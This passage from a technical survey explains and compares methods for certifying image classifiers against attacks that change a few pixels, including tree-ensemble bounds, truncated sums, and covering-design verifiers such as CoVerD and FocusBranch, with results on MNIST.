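Each check took about a hundredth of a second on a laptop-class processor. Because the method is exact, every additional error is an image that the model misclassifies after some one-pixel change. These models had been trained to resist $\ell_\infty$ changes, and 20 stumps can use at most 20 of the 784 pixels, so each of those pixels has a large influence on the prediction. More stumps on more pixels might do better, but the paper's robust training experiments target $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ changes. The figures are also weak evidence about the full ten-digit task, which is harder.

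### Trees and forests

A decision tree applies a series of threshold tests to an image, and the results determine which leaf, and so which label, the image gets. The images that reach a given leaf form a box, so the distance from an image to a leaf is the number of pixels whose values lie outside that box, as in Box-NN. Unlike in Box-NN, every image lies inside exactly one box, and an attacker only has to reach a leaf with a different label. If the nearest such leaf is $q$ pixels away, the exact radius is $q - 1$, with no halving.

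That radius is usually tiny. If the last test on an image's path separates two leaves with different labels, changing the tested pixel is enough to change the predicted label.

Adding up many trees makes the classifier more accurate, but the simple rule no longer works because the effect of changing one pixel can now depend on another. Suppose one tree subtracts 5 from the score only when pixels 1 and 2 are both dark. If both start white, darkening either one alone doesn't change the score, but darkening both lowers it by 5. Kantchelian and colleagues prove that attacking sums of trees is NP-complete. They translate each clause of a logic formula into a small tree, so that some input gets a positive score exactly when the formula has a solution.

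A mixed-integer program can still find the smallest attack on a tree ensemble in many practical cases. The program minimizes the number of changed pixels. It has a yes-or-no variable for each threshold test, a variable for each leaf, and linear constraints that keep the tests and leaves consistent. At telling "2" from "6", a sum of 1,000 boosted trees had an error rate of 0.25% and a random forest of 80 trees had 0.20%, but both were easier to fool than the linear classifiers, the neural network and the other models in the comparison.

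Kantchelian and colleagues then hardened the boosted trees. Before adding each new tree, they altered up to 28 pixels in every training image to mislead the trees built so far, and trained on the altered images as well. The error fell slightly to 0.20%, and the model became the hardest of all to fool by changing a few pixels, though easier to fool with faint changes. It also became too hard to verify, with the solver still running after a day. The published robustness of the hardened model is therefore only an upper bound, based on the best attacks found in an hour.

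Wang and colleagues offer a faster lower bound for sums of trees. They divide the trees into small groups and, within each group, list the combinations of leaves that a single attack could reach together. Each leaf covers a box of inputs, and the intersection of these boxes is also a box, so counting the pixels that must change to enter it shows whether the combination is within the budget. The leaves must be checked together because one may need a change to pixel 1 and another a change to pixel 2, in which case reaching both takes two changes. Adding up the worst score from every group gives a valid but pessimistic bound, because the worst scores may come from different attacks.

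The method covers $\ell_0$ budgets, but the published results for tree ensembles are for $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$. With a total brightness change of at most 0.3, which is too little to turn a single black pixel white, the bound gave an error of 4.20% for "1" or "5", the same as the exact method. For "2" or "6", the bound gave 8.80% and the exact method gave 8.60%.

Another way around the difficulty is to limit which trees each pixel can affect. In *Feature Partitioning for Robust Tree Ensembles and their Certification in Adversarial Scenarios*, Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2020) divide the features into $2r + 1$ separate groups and train one tree on each, so $r$ changes cannot affect a majority of the trees. FPA later did the same with neural networks. To improve accuracy, Calzavara and colleagues repeat the process with new random partitions and pool all the trees, so a pixel may appear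 in one tree per partition.

The certificate for the pooled forest uses the fact that a tree's answer depends only on the pixels it tests along the image's path. A tree counts as lost if the attacker changes any of those pixels, and the certificate depends on the largest number of trees that can be lost when $r$ pixels change. This number is hard to compute exactly, as with overlapping groups in FPA, but counting the trees lost to each pixel alone and adding the $r$ largest counts gives a safe overestimate.

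### A smoothed tree

With trees, knowing the base classifier can also strengthen a voting certificate. For their random replacement scheme, Lee and colleagues can compute the true worst case if the base classifier is a decision tree on black-and-white inputs that tests no pixel more than once.

Suppose each pixel keeps its colour with probability $\kappa = 0.8$ and all four pixels of an image are white. The tree asks about pixel 1 first:

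- If pixel 1 is white, it asks about pixel 2 and answers "3" if that is white. Otherwise it asks about pixel 4, and answers "3" for white and "5" for black.
- If pixel 1 is black, it asks about pixel 3, and answers "3" for white and "5" for black.

The share of votes for "3" is $0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.96$ on the first branch and 0.8 on the second, so the total is $0.8 \times 0.96 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.928$. No sampling is necessary. The worst single change is to pixel 3, which lowers the share on the second branch to 0.2 and the total to 0.808. The general proof uses only the total of 0.928 and guarantees 0.712.

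For larger trees and budgets, Lee and colleagues work upwards from the leaves. Let $A(i, r)$ be the lowest share that $r$ changes can produce below node $i$, and let $a$ be the child that the unaltered image would go to and $b$ the other child. Then $A(i, r)$ is the smaller of

$$\min_{0 \le s \le r}\; \kappa A(a, s) + (1-\kappa) A(b, r-s)$$

and

$$\min_{0 \le s \le r-1}\; (1-\kappa) A(a, s) + \kappa A(b, r-1-s).$$

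In the second expression, the attacker uses one change on the pixel tested at node $i$, which swaps the two probabilities. Splitting the remaining changes between the branches is valid because they share no pixels.

Lee and colleagues took their measurements on chemical data rather than MNIST, using 1,513 molecules, each described by 1,024 yes-or-no features for the presence of chemical substructures. The exact worst-case probability was higher than the general guarantee by 0.358 on average for one changed feature and by 0.402 for two. For an ordinary tree without smoothing, one change was always enough to push the predicted probability to the wrong extreme. The gain is large, but the method does not extend to trees that reuse a feature or to sums of trees.

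### Discarding the extreme contributions

The linear rule depends on pixels having a limited range. If an attacker could set a value to anything at all, one pixel with a nonzero weight would decide the label. Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2021), in *Robust Classification Under $\ell_0$ Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model*, study this stronger attacker and borrow a remedy from robust statistics. They sort the contributions $w_i x_i$ from largest to smallest, as $s_1 \ge \dots \ge s_d$, discard the $t$ largest and the $t$ smallest, and add up the rest:

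$$\langle w, x \rangle_t = \sum_{i=t+1}^{d-t} s_i.$$

In the five-pixel example with $t = 1$, the classifier discards 1.8 and one of the −0.4s, and the score including $b$ is 2.4. If an attacker lowers pixel 1's contribution to −1,000, the classifier discards that value and the largest, 1.0. The remaining terms sum to 0, so the score is 1.0 and the label does not change.

This reasoning gives a certificate for each image. Lowering a contribution never raises the truncated sum, so the worst attack makes $r$ of the largest contributions extremely negative. For $r \le t$, the sum can then fall no lower than

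$$\sum_{i=t+r+1}^{d-t+r} s_i,$$

and the label "3" is safe if this plus $b$ is positive. Delgosha and colleagues instead use a looser inequality, in which the attacked truncated sum differs from the original full sum by at most $8t$ times the largest contribution in absolute value. In the example that allows a shift of 14.4, while the real shift is at most 2.8. The looser inequality suits their purpose, which is to bound the average error over a whole distribution.

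#### Optimal on average, in very high dimensions

In their setting, two labels are equally likely and have average inputs that are negatives of each other. Each input is its label's average plus Gaussian noise. They scale the problem so that the best classifier without an attacker, which is linear, has an error of about 16%.

When all $d$ coordinates are equally informative and their noise is independent, the attacker's power increases abruptly at around $\sqrt{d}$ changed coordinates. A truncated sum has nearly the same 16% error as with no attacker if the number of changes is well below $\sqrt{d}$. Once it is well above, the attacker can make the inputs look the same under both labels, so no classifier does better than a coin toss. The attacker does this by replacing some of the values that point to the true label with random ones, just often enough to cancel the evidence.

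Truncation may not be enough when some coordinates are more informative than others. Delgosha and colleagues give an example in which a classifier does better by ignoring the single most informative coordinate. Ignoring it raises the number of changes the classifier can withstand from roughly $d^{1/3}$ to roughly $d^{1/2}$. With independent noise, choosing which coordinates to ignore and then truncating is asymptotically optimal, meaning that as $d$ grows, the error approaches the lowest that any classifier could achieve against the same attacker. *Binary Classification Under $\ell_0$ Attacks for General Noise Distribution* (2022) extends the approach beyond Gaussian noise by truncating the evidence that each coordinate gives for a label.

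At the size of an MNIST image, these results guarantee almost nothing. For equally informative coordinates, the upper bound on the error is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\ln d}} + \bar\Phi\!\left(1 - \frac{16\,r\sqrt{2 \ln d}}{\sqrt d}\right),$$

where $\bar\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds $z$. With $d = 784$ and $r = 1$, it is above 100%. The matching impossibility result starts at about 187 changed pixels. Real images also do not follow the model, and an average error would not identify which images are safe.

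#### Attack tests on MNIST

Beliaev, Hassani and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks*, put truncation into a neural network. Each neuron in the first of five layers discards its 10 largest and 10 smallest contributions, and the later layers are ordinary. They trained the network on images altered by Sparse-RS, the random-search attack, with a budget of 10 pixels. It labelled 98.73% of unaltered MNIST images correctly. The table shows its accuracy under Sparse-RS when the attack can query the network more often:

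| Changed pixels | 300 queries | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95.5% | 94.7% | 93.0% |
| 5 | 93.6% | 89.7% | 81.8% |
| 8 | 85.9% | 73.2% | 58.8% |

The same network without truncation scored 0% in every case, even after training on attacked images. But at 8 pixels, the truncated network's accuracy fell 27 points between 300 and 5,000 queries, with no sign that the decline stops there. These accuracies under attack are upper bounds on robustness, so the 58.8% is not comparable to a certified accuracy.

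The attacker in these tests could also push pixels to 100 times their normal range, which accounts for much of the ordinary network's failure. Under the Pointwise attack, the median number of changes needed to fool the ordinary network was 1 with the extended range and 13 with the normal range. For the truncated network, the medians were 17 and 21. Clipping image inputs to the normal range would remove most of the truncated network's advantage without altering normal images.

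The certificate for randomised ablation holds for any pixel values, including out-of-range ones. Beliaev and colleagues also describe the method as ineffective against out-of-range values, although they did not manage to test it.

The paper provides no certificates for its own network. The truncated-sum formula limits how far an attack can move each first-layer neuron. One could carry those limits through the remaining layers, but the resulting bounds might be too loose to prove much.

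## Verifying an ordinary network pixel set by pixel set

Verifiers handle networks that weren't designed for proofs by carrying bounds on the network's values from layer to layer. The verifier tries to prove that every margin, the predicted label's score minus another label's score, stays positive for any change within the attacker's budget.

### Straight lines around a bent function

The networks in this section alternate between two steps. The first computes weighted sums of the previous layer's values. These sums are easy to bound because they are linear. The second step, ReLU, turns negative values into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. ReLU bends at zero, so the verifier encloses it between two straight lines.

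Suppose the verifier has worked out that a neuron's weighted sum $z$ lies between −2 and 6. Over that range,

$$z \le \max(z, 0) \le 0.75z + 1.5.$$

The verifier substitutes these lines into the next weighted sum and continues to the output. This gives a linear function of the pixels that never exceeds the margin. If the function's smallest value over the allowed images is positive, the margin is positive for all of them.

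The lines lose some accuracy. At $z = 0$ the true output is 0, but the upper line allows 1.5. If $z$ ranged from −1 to 3, the upper line would allow only 0.75 there. If it ranged from 1 to 3, ReLU would leave $z$ unchanged and no accuracy would be lost. Errors from many neurons add up, so a verifier can prove much more about a small set of images, where the ranges are narrower, than about a large one.

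GPUPoly, which Müller, Serre and colleagues (2021) present in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, runs this calculation on graphics cards. Exact verification is NP-hard, so GPUPoly approximates and returns either "robust" or "possibly non-robust". A negative bound may mean that an attack exists or only that the lines were too loose. GPUPoly works on boxes, which are sets of images defined by an interval for each pixel. To cover every change to 30 particular MNIST pixels, the intervals for those pixels run from 0 to 1, and the other 754 pixels are fixed at their original values.

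When the bounds fail, an exact method can settle the question. It gives each neuron that could be on either side of the bend a yes-or-no variable $a$, and describes the neuron's output $u$ with linear constraints. For a $z$ between −2 and 6, they are

$$u \ge 0, \quad u \ge z, \quad u \le 6a, \quad u \le z + 2(1 - a).$$

With $a = 1$ they force $u = z$, and with $a = 0$ they force $u = 0$. A mixed-integer solver then either finds an allowed image on which another label's score reaches the original label's, or proves that none exists. In the worst case it has to consider both values of $a$ for every undecided neuron, which is over a million combinations for 20 neurons. Such a solver already fails to scale at three pixels when given the whole few-pixel problem. The verifiers below therefore use it only for sets of exactly $r$ pixels that the bounds could not settle.

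### Blocks that cover every set of pixels

The direct approach gives the box verifier one box for each set of $r$ pixels. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen call this infeasible beyond two pixels. Verifying larger blocks of pixels reduces the number of proofs, because if the label is safe when 30 particular pixels can all change at once, it is also safe for each of the 142,506 sets of five pixels among them.

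A covering design is a collection of blocks chosen so that every set of $r$ pixels lies inside at least one block. If the label is safe for every block, it is safe for the whole image. Here is a design for an image with seven pixels and an attacker who can change two:

$$\{1,2,3\},\ \{1,4,5\},\ \{1,6,7\},\ \{2,4,6\},\ \{2,5,7\},\ \{3,4,7\},\ \{3,5,6\}.$$

If an attacker picks pixels 4 and 7, both lie in the block $\{3,4,7\}$. Each of the 21 possible pairs lies in exactly one of the seven blocks, so seven proofs, one per block, can replace 21. This design is called the Fano plane.

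Suppose six of the blocks pass and $\{2,5,7\}$ fails. This does not prove that an attack exists, because the box lets all three pixels change and the attacker can change only two. The verifier splits the block into the pairs $\{2,5\}$, $\{2,7\}$ and $\{5,7\}$ and checks each one. If only $\{5,7\}$ fails, the exact solver checks that pair. In total, this takes ten calls to the box verifier and one to the exact solver.

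The savings are much larger on MNIST. For five changed pixels, the table divides the total number of five-pixel sets by the number that fit in one block:

| Pixels per block | Five-pixel sets in one block | Fewest possible blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 2.4 trillion |
| 20 | 15,504 | 157 million |
| 50 | 2.1 million | 1.2 million |
| 100 | 75 million | 32,000 |

Real designs need more blocks than this, because some sets end up in several blocks.

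### Choosing the block size

Large blocks cover more sets but fail verification more often. Calzone, which Shapira, Avneri and Drachsler-Cohen introduced in 2023, estimates this trade-off for each image before starting the proof. It draws 400 random blocks of each size, runs GPUPoly on them, and records how many pass and how long a check takes.

Calzone then uses dynamic programming to plan how to split blocks that fail. Let $p_b$ be the share of $b$-pixel blocks that pass, $\tau_b$ the time for one check, and $N(b, b')$ the number of blocks needed to cover $b$ pixels with blocks of $b'$. In simplified form, the expected time to settle a block is

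$$E_b = \tau_b + (1 - p_b) \min_{r \le b' < b} N(b, b')\, E_{b'}.$$

The program starts with blocks of $r$ pixels, which go to the exact solver if they fail, and works up to larger blocks. As a simplification, it ignores the fact that pieces of a failed block are more likely to fail than random blocks of the same size.

Larger blocks mean fewer to check, but more of them can fail and need splitting. Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs*, give an example in which 94.05% of 34-pixel blocks passed but only 65.85% of 41-pixel blocks did. For an MNIST-sized image and four changed pixels, a design needs at least 337,000 blocks of 34 pixels or 154,000 blocks of 41. At these pass rates, about 20,000 of the smaller blocks would fail, compared with 53,000 of the larger ones. If splitting a failed block takes equally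 long at either size, the larger blocks save time only when each split needs fewer than about six further verifier calls.

Sampling affects only the speed of the proof. If the estimates are wrong, the verifier chooses poor block sizes and takes longer, but it still has to prove every block safe before it issues a certificate.

Calzone typically finished within minutes, but its hardest cases, such as those with five changed pixels, took hours.

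#### Blocks of unequal size

Some of the most efficient designs come from finite geometry, but they exist only for certain numbers of points. The Fano plane, for example, has seven points, so it doesn't fit an image with six pixels. CoVerD, the verifier by Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues, solves this by taking a design with more points than the image has pixels and removing the extra points.

Dropping point 7 from the Fano plane leaves

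$$\{1,2,3\},\ \{1,4,5\},\ \{1,6\},\ \{2,4,6\},\ \{2,5\},\ \{3,4\},\ \{3,5,6\}.$$

These blocks still cover each of the 15 pairs of the remaining six points exactly once. They now differ in size, which is fine for verification, although a traditional design would require equal blocks.

CoVerD uses a formula to predict the mean and variance of each candidate design's block sizes, because there are many large designs and building each one to estimate its running time would take too much time and memory. If the original blocks have $b$ points out of $v$ and the program keeps $d$ of the $v$ points at random, a block keeps $bd/v$ of its points on average. In the small example, that is $3 \times 6/7 \approx 2.6$. The variance matters because a few very large blocks can fail and take a long time to split. After choosing a design, CoVerD generates its blocks as it needs them, so it never has to store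 the whole design.

In the paper's running example, the chosen design had 292,561 blocks. The proof took 23.49 minutes and 659,326 calls to the box verifier, about 470 calls a second. More than half the calls therefore checked something other than the original blocks, presumably mostly pieces of blocks that had failed.

On average, CoVerD was 2.8 times as fast as Calzone with four changed pixels and 5.1 times as fast with five. It also verified some images against six changed pixels in 42 minutes.

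### Bounds over the few-pixel set itself

Within each block, Calzone and CoVerD both allow many more changes than the attacker can make. When a block has 50 pixels, the box lets all 50 change together, although the attacker can change only five. In November 2025, Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen replaced the box with the set of images that the attacker can produce by changing pixels in the block.

Their example has three inputs between −1 and 1, and the attacker can change two of them. The inputs start at −0.3, 0 and 0.65, and the first neuron computes $2y_1 - 3y_2 + 7y_3$, which is 3.95. Changing the inputs one at a time can lower this value by up to 1.4, 3 and 11.55. As with a linear classifier, the worst attack on $r$ inputs makes the $r$ largest drops.

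| Set of inputs | Total drop | Lower bound on the neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Box | all three: 15.95 | −12.00 |
| Few-pixel set | two largest: 14.55 | −10.60 |
| Scaled $\ell_1$-like shape | twice the largest: 23.10 | −19.15 |

The goal is to prove that the network's output can't be negative. After the remaining layers, the lower bound is −1 with the box and 0.05 with the few-pixel set, so only the bound from the few-pixel set proves this.

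The convex hull is the overlap of the box in the first row and the scaled $\ell_1$-like shape in the last row, which limits the pixels' total movement to $r$ full moves. A linear function has the same minimum over the few-pixel set as over its convex hull, so the sum of the $r$ largest drops gives the best bound for a linear function over the hull. The verifier never has to construct the hull.

The $\ell_1$-like shape alone can give loose bounds even when its volume is close to the hull's. With 20 free pixels and two changes, its volume is only about 0.002% larger than the hull's, while the box's is more than a trillion times as large. The bounds can be loose because a linear function reaches its minimum at a corner, and the $\ell_1$-like shape has corners where a single pixel moves $r$ times as far as its range allows. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen tested the three sets on three networks,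 with 500 random groups of pixels for each group size up to 200. When the attacker could change more than four pixels, even the box gave better bounds than the $\ell_1$-like shape.

#### Better bounds still need blocks

The new bound can also cover the whole image at once, but this rarely works for convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the image. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen tried it on eight networks, using the first 100 test images for each and allowing one changed pixel. For a fully connected MNIST network, the bound alone proved robustness for 94 of the 97 images that Calzone had already shown to be robust. For three convolutional MNIST networks, it proved robustness for between 36 and 57 of about 95 such images. For a larger MNIST network, two Fashion-MNIST networks and a CIFAR-10 network, it proved robustness for none.

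The bound is more useful inside CoVerD, where each block has at most 200 free pixels. CoVerD can now verify larger blocks, so it needs fewer of them. On its hardest benchmarks, the new bound made CoVerD between 1.24 and 7.07 times as fast, with a geometric mean of 3.16. These runs used eight A100 graphics cards and a limit of five hours per image. The ratios leave out images on which the original CoVerD ran out of time in all three repetitions, so they may understate the gain. The new version was sometimes slower, but only on images that both versions settled within minutes.

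### FocusBranch: limiting the changes outside a focus set

In CoVerD, all the changed pixels must lie inside one block. FocusBranch, which Deng and colleagues published in November 2026, relaxes this requirement. Each of its subproblems, or nodes, has a focus set $S$ and a level $l$, and covers the attacks that change at most $r$ pixels in total and at most $r - l$ pixels outside $S$. An attack that changes $r$ pixels must therefore change at least $l$ of them inside $S$.

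Take an image with eight pixels, a budget of $r = 4$, the focus set $\{1,3,7,8\}$ and level 2. An attack on pixels 1, 3, 5 and 6 belongs to this node, because only pixels 5 and 6 are outside the focus set. An attack on pixels 2, 4, 5 and 7 does not, because three of its pixels are outside.

At level 0, with an empty focus set, the node contains every attack within the budget. At level $r$, all changes must be inside $S$. The node is then the same as one of CoVerD's blocks with the few-pixel bound, but the levels between 0 and $r$ are new.

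#### Two ways to split a node

If the focus set has more than $l$ pixels, FocusBranch covers it with smaller sets, chosen so that any $l$ of its pixels appear together in at least one of them. It could split the node above into three nodes at level 2, with focus sets $\{1,3,7\}$, $\{1,3,8\}$ and $\{3,7,8\}$. Each of the six pairs of pixels in the original focus set appears in at least one of these. Deng and colleagues call this super branching.

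If the focus set has exactly $l$ pixels, FocusBranch adds one pixel to it and raises the level by one, a step called concrete branching. The node with focus set $\{1,3\}$ at level 2 has six children, one for each remaining pixel, such as $\{1,2,3\}$ at level 3. A node that reaches $r$ pixels at level $r$ cannot be split again, so the exact solver handles it if the bounds fail.

Concrete branching can settle many attacks early. On MNIST with $r = 5$, one proof for a pair of pixels at level 2 covers every set of five that includes the pair, about 79 million sets. FocusBranch also drops a child if any of its possible parents is safe. Suppose it starts with single pixels and proves the nodes for all but 50 of them. Any pair that includes a proven pixel is already safe, so only 1,225 of the 306,936 pairs remain to be checked.

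#### The bound for a node

To bound a linear function over a node, FocusBranch does not need to list the sets of pixels that the attacker might change. Let $c_i$ be the most that changing pixel $i$ can add to the function $g$. The maximum over the node is

$$g(x) + \sum_{i \in P} c_i + \sum_{i \in Q} c_i,$$

where $P$ contains the $l$ pixels in $S$ with the largest contributions, and $Q$ contains the $r - l$ pixels with the largest contributions among all the others. Once the attack includes the pixels in $P$, it satisfies the node's condition, and the attacker can spend the rest of the budget anywhere. The minimum works the same way with the largest drops.

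In the eight-pixel example, $P$ is $\{1,7\}$ and $Q$ is $\{2,4\}$. The contributions below are one set of values that gives this result:

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the focus set | yes | no | yes | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Largest contribution | 3 | 9 | 1 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

Without the node's condition, the attacker would pick pixels 2, 4, 5 and 6 and add 30. All four are outside the focus set, where the node allows only two changes. The worst attack in the node adds $3 + 4 + 9 + 8 = 24$.

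Splitting the node lowers some of the bounds further. The children with focus sets $\{1,3,7\}$, $\{1,3,8\}$ and $\{3,7,8\}$ have maximum increases of 24, 22 and 23. If the label were safe against any increase below 23.5, only the first child would need more work. In a real network, the effect builds up across layers because FocusBranch uses the node's bound at every layer, and narrower ranges in the early layers bring the lines that bound ReLU closer together in the later ones.

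#### The planner

FocusBranch chooses a starting level and block sizes separately for each image. Its planner samples nodes at every level, estimates how often they pass and how long each check takes, and picks the plan with the shortest predicted time. In most of the experiments, it checks up to 800 samples of each size for nodes whose focus set is larger than the level.

If all sampled nodes of several sizes pass, their raw pass rates are all 100%, and the plan would depend on tiny differences in timing. The planner therefore fits a smooth curve in which the pass rate never rises with the size of the focus set. It also follows the nodes with the worst bounds from level to level, because a random sample can easily miss a few very hard nodes. If it finds such nodes at levels 3 to 6, it limits the average size of the starting blocks at that level to 15 pixels.

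The plan is still sensitive to timing noise, so repeated runs can verify slightly different sets of borderline images. As with Calzone, the noise affects which proofs finish in time but not whether they are valid.

Deng and colleagues tested both ways of branching on a fully connected MNIST network, using 70 images and five changed pixels. The full program verified 61 images. A version that started from the whole set of attacks and used only concrete branching verified 49, and one that started at level 5 and used only super branching verified 56.

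### How far the verifiers get

Deng and colleagues compared FocusBranch with both versions of CoVerD on nine small MNIST networks and two small Fashion-MNIST networks, using 100 images for each. They first searched for attacks with σ-zero, a gradient-based program. At each budget, they kept only the correctly classified images with no known successful attack within that budget. The verifiers then had up to 1,800 seconds for each remaining image.

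| Changed pixels | Candidates | FocusBranch | CoVerD with few-pixel bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 940 | 940 | 940 |
| 4 | 849 | 839 | 782 |
| 5 | 740 | 641 | 375 |
| 6 | 646 | 367 | 131 |

At five pixels, the original CoVerD verified 100 candidates. FocusBranch verified 641, which is 87% of the candidates but 58% of the 1,100 image-network combinations the researchers started with. The 87% measures how many of the open cases the verifier could settle, so it would rise if a better attack removed more of the images that are not robust, even if the verifier proved nothing new.

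The comparison is also mainly about speed. The earlier CoVerD experiments allowed five hours per image, ten times the limit here, so the original program would probably have verified more than 100 candidates under its usual conditions. FocusBranch also checks nodes in large batches, which the newer version of CoVerD cannot do. Batching accounts for much of FocusBranch's advantage on convolutional networks, where it verified 274 candidates and the newer CoVerD verified 196. The planner rarely starts below the top level on these networks. It does so more often on fully connected networks, where the gap was wider, at 367 to 179.

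Going from five to six pixels multiplies the number of pixel sets by 130, and FocusBranch's success rate falls from 87% to 57%. The drop is much steeper for some networks. On the larger of the two Fashion-MNIST networks, it verified 32 of 54 candidates at five pixels but only 4 of 47 at six.

Training also affects how many candidates can be verified. Deng and colleagues trained one of the MNIST networks further to resist few-pixel changes. At five pixels, FocusBranch verified 61 of 70 candidates for the retrained network and 47 of 68 for the original. At six pixels, it verified 29 of 60 and 13 of 59, respectively. Five of the six fully connected networks had this kind of training, so results for networks trained in the usual way may be closer to the lower figures.

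Larger networks and colour images are harder still. Most of the networks above have between 384 and 4,504 neurons. For an MNIST network with 34,688 neurons, the researchers tested only ten images, with three changed pixels, and doubled the time limit to an hour. FocusBranch verified eight of nine candidates in an average of 13 minutes. On a CIFAR-10 network with 4,852 neurons, again with ten images and three changed pixels, it verified four of five candidates in an average of five minutes. In both cases, the bounds were so loose that the exact solver had to do much of the work.

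### The price of leaving the network unchanged

A verifier gives a deterministic proof for a network that remains fast and accurate, but the proof is slow and so far works only for small networks and a few changed pixels. With three changed pixels, FocusBranch took less than a tenth of a second per verified image on the smallest network and about 17 seconds on the slowest of the eleven networks. With five, it averaged 75 seconds for fully connected networks and 151 seconds for convolutional ones, on a server with four H100 graphics cards. At 75 seconds each, 10,000 test images would take almost nine days, and images the verifier fails to settle can take the full half hour allowed. Randomised ablation certifies an MNIST image in less than a second on one older card, but makes ordinary predictions slower.

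Each run of the verifier also tests only one pixel budget. A proof for five pixels covers four as well, but finding an image's largest certified radius requires trying successive budgets until the proof fails or time runs out. A vote or a box classifier gives the radius directly.

In return, the verifier has no built-in limit like the one in a voting proof. Deng and colleagues prove that, with a correct exact solver and unlimited time, FocusBranch would certify every image that is robust within the chosen budget. In practice, the time limit restricts what it can certify, and they suggest tightening the bounds on each neuron to prove more in the available time. Their program keeps the lines that bound ReLU fixed, whereas other verifiers adjust the slopes of the lower lines to improve the final bound. The same adjustment could let more nodes pass without further splitting, but each node would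 take longer to check.

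## What the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST comparisons show

Pal and colleagues compared the voting and box methods on MNIST by median certified radius. The accuracies below are for unaltered images. Those in the middle three rows come from Hammoudeh and Lowd, and the one in the last row comes from Levine and Feizi.

| Method | Guarantee | Median certified radius | Accuracy | Work per certified prediction |
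|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box-NN | Deterministic | 13 | Plotted, no figure given | One comparison with each stored box |
| FPA with run-off, $T = 60$ | Deterministic | 12 | 87.2% | One pass through each of 60 small networks |
| Ablation with Jia and colleagues' bounds, $k = 25$ | Probabilistic | 10 | 93.1% | About 100,000 passes through one network |
| FPA with plain voting, $T = 25$ | Deterministic | 9 | 95.8% | One pass through each of 25 small networks |
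| Original ablation, $k = 45$ | Probabilistic | 8 | 96.7% | About 11,000 passes through one network |

Box-NN has the highest median certified radius, but the comparison is incomplete without its accuracy, because the other methods can gain radius by giving up accuracy. For example, when FPA with run-off goes from 25 models to 60, its median rises from 10 to 12 but its accuracy falls from 96.1% to 87.2%.

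Pal and colleagues report that Box-NN's certified accuracy is lower than that of ablation and plain-voting FPA against small attacks and higher against most larger ones. For FPA with run-off, they claim only that Box-NN has the higher median. Box-NN's training may contribute to this pattern, because it maximizes the average certified radius and gives small attacks no extra weight.

### Accuracy at the same median

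Hammoudeh and Lowd tested ablation and FPA at many settings. For each method, the table shows the most accurate setting that reaches a given median on MNIST. Ablation uses Jia and colleagues' bounds, and FPA uses the run-off.

| Median of at least | Ablation | FPA |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98.7% ($k = 95$) | 97.0% ($T = 15$) |
| 7 | 98.0% ($k = 65$) | 97.0% ($T = 15$) |
| 8 | 97.4% ($k = 55$) | 96.5% ($T = 20$) |
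| 9 | 96.1% ($k = 40$) | 96.1% ($T = 25$) |
| 10 | 93.1% ($k = 25$) | 96.1% ($T = 25$) |
| 11 | Not reached | 93.1% ($T = 35$) |
| 12 | Not reached | 87.2% ($T = 60$) |

Ablation is slightly more accurate up to a median of 8 pixels, and FPA is clearly better from 10. Some of ablation's lead may come from the choice of settings, since Hammoudeh and Lowd tried no ensemble sizes between 10 and 15 or between 15 and 20. FPA loses 3 points of accuracy when the median rises from 10 to 11, and almost 6 more when it rises from 11 to 12.

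The median is one point on the certified accuracy curve. The next table covers more of it, using the best of ten settings for each attack size:

| Changed pixels | Ablation | FPA |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 88.5% | 88.7% |
| 8 | 62.4% | 71.5% |
| 12 | 39.4% | 50.5% |
| 16 | 24.4% | 37.1% |
| 24 | 13.5% | 20.8% |

FPA and ablation are level at four pixels, and FPA leads by nearly 13 percentage points at 16. At 24 pixels, ablation certifies little more than 11.35% of images, the accuracy a classifier would get by predicting "1" for every image.

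No single classifier achieves a whole column of this table. The 60-model ensemble that certifies 50.5% of images at 12 pixels certifies only 76.6% at four, 12 points less than the 25-model ensemble. Box-NN's published curve comes from one classifier, and Pal and colleagues say they did no dedicated tuning. Comparing it with the best FPA setting for each attack size would therefore favour FPA, but comparing it with any one FPA setting would ignore the fact that users can choose $T$ in advance.

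### What a lead of one pixel means

FPA only narrowly reaches its median of 12. Its certified accuracy at 12 pixels is 50.52%, or 5,052 of the 10,000 test images, so losing 53 of them would lower the median to 11. From 12 to 16 pixels, certified accuracy falls by an average of 3.4 percentage points per pixel. If the decline is steady, FPA certifies about 47% of images at 13 pixels, where Box-NN certifies at least 50%.

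Repeated experiments can also differ by a pixel. Hammoudeh and Lowd reran the original ablation method at the same twenty values of $k$ that Levine and Feizi used. In four cases, including $k = 25$ and $k = 35$, the new median was one pixel higher, possibly because of the newly trained networks or the different sampling settings. Box-NN starts from a random selection of training images, so its median could vary too, and a stricter treatment of ties might lower it to 12. It is therefore unclear whether Box-NN or FPA has the higher median. These variations are less likely to explain Box-NN's lead over ablation, which is three to five pixels.

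The confidence level of the ablation certificates makes little difference to the ranking. Pal and colleagues used 95% and Hammoudeh and Lowd used 99.99%, but both obtained the same best medians, 8 and 10. Box-NN and FPA still give a stronger guarantee because their proofs are deterministic, and FPA's also covers tampering with the same pixel positions in the training images.

The base networks may matter more. Hammoudeh and Lowd used Levine and Feizi's published training code for ablation, but different networks and training settings for FPA. Some of FPA's lead over ablation could therefore come from better networks rather than from the way it divides the pixels.

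Pal and colleagues took FPA's results from Hammoudeh and Lowd's tables because they knew of no public code. The lack of code is a minor problem on MNIST, where both papers use the standard test images, but it matters more on Fashion-MNIST, for which Hammoudeh and Lowd published no results. The 2024 version of their paper links to code, so anyone can now run the missing comparison.

### Fashion-MNIST has only one competitor

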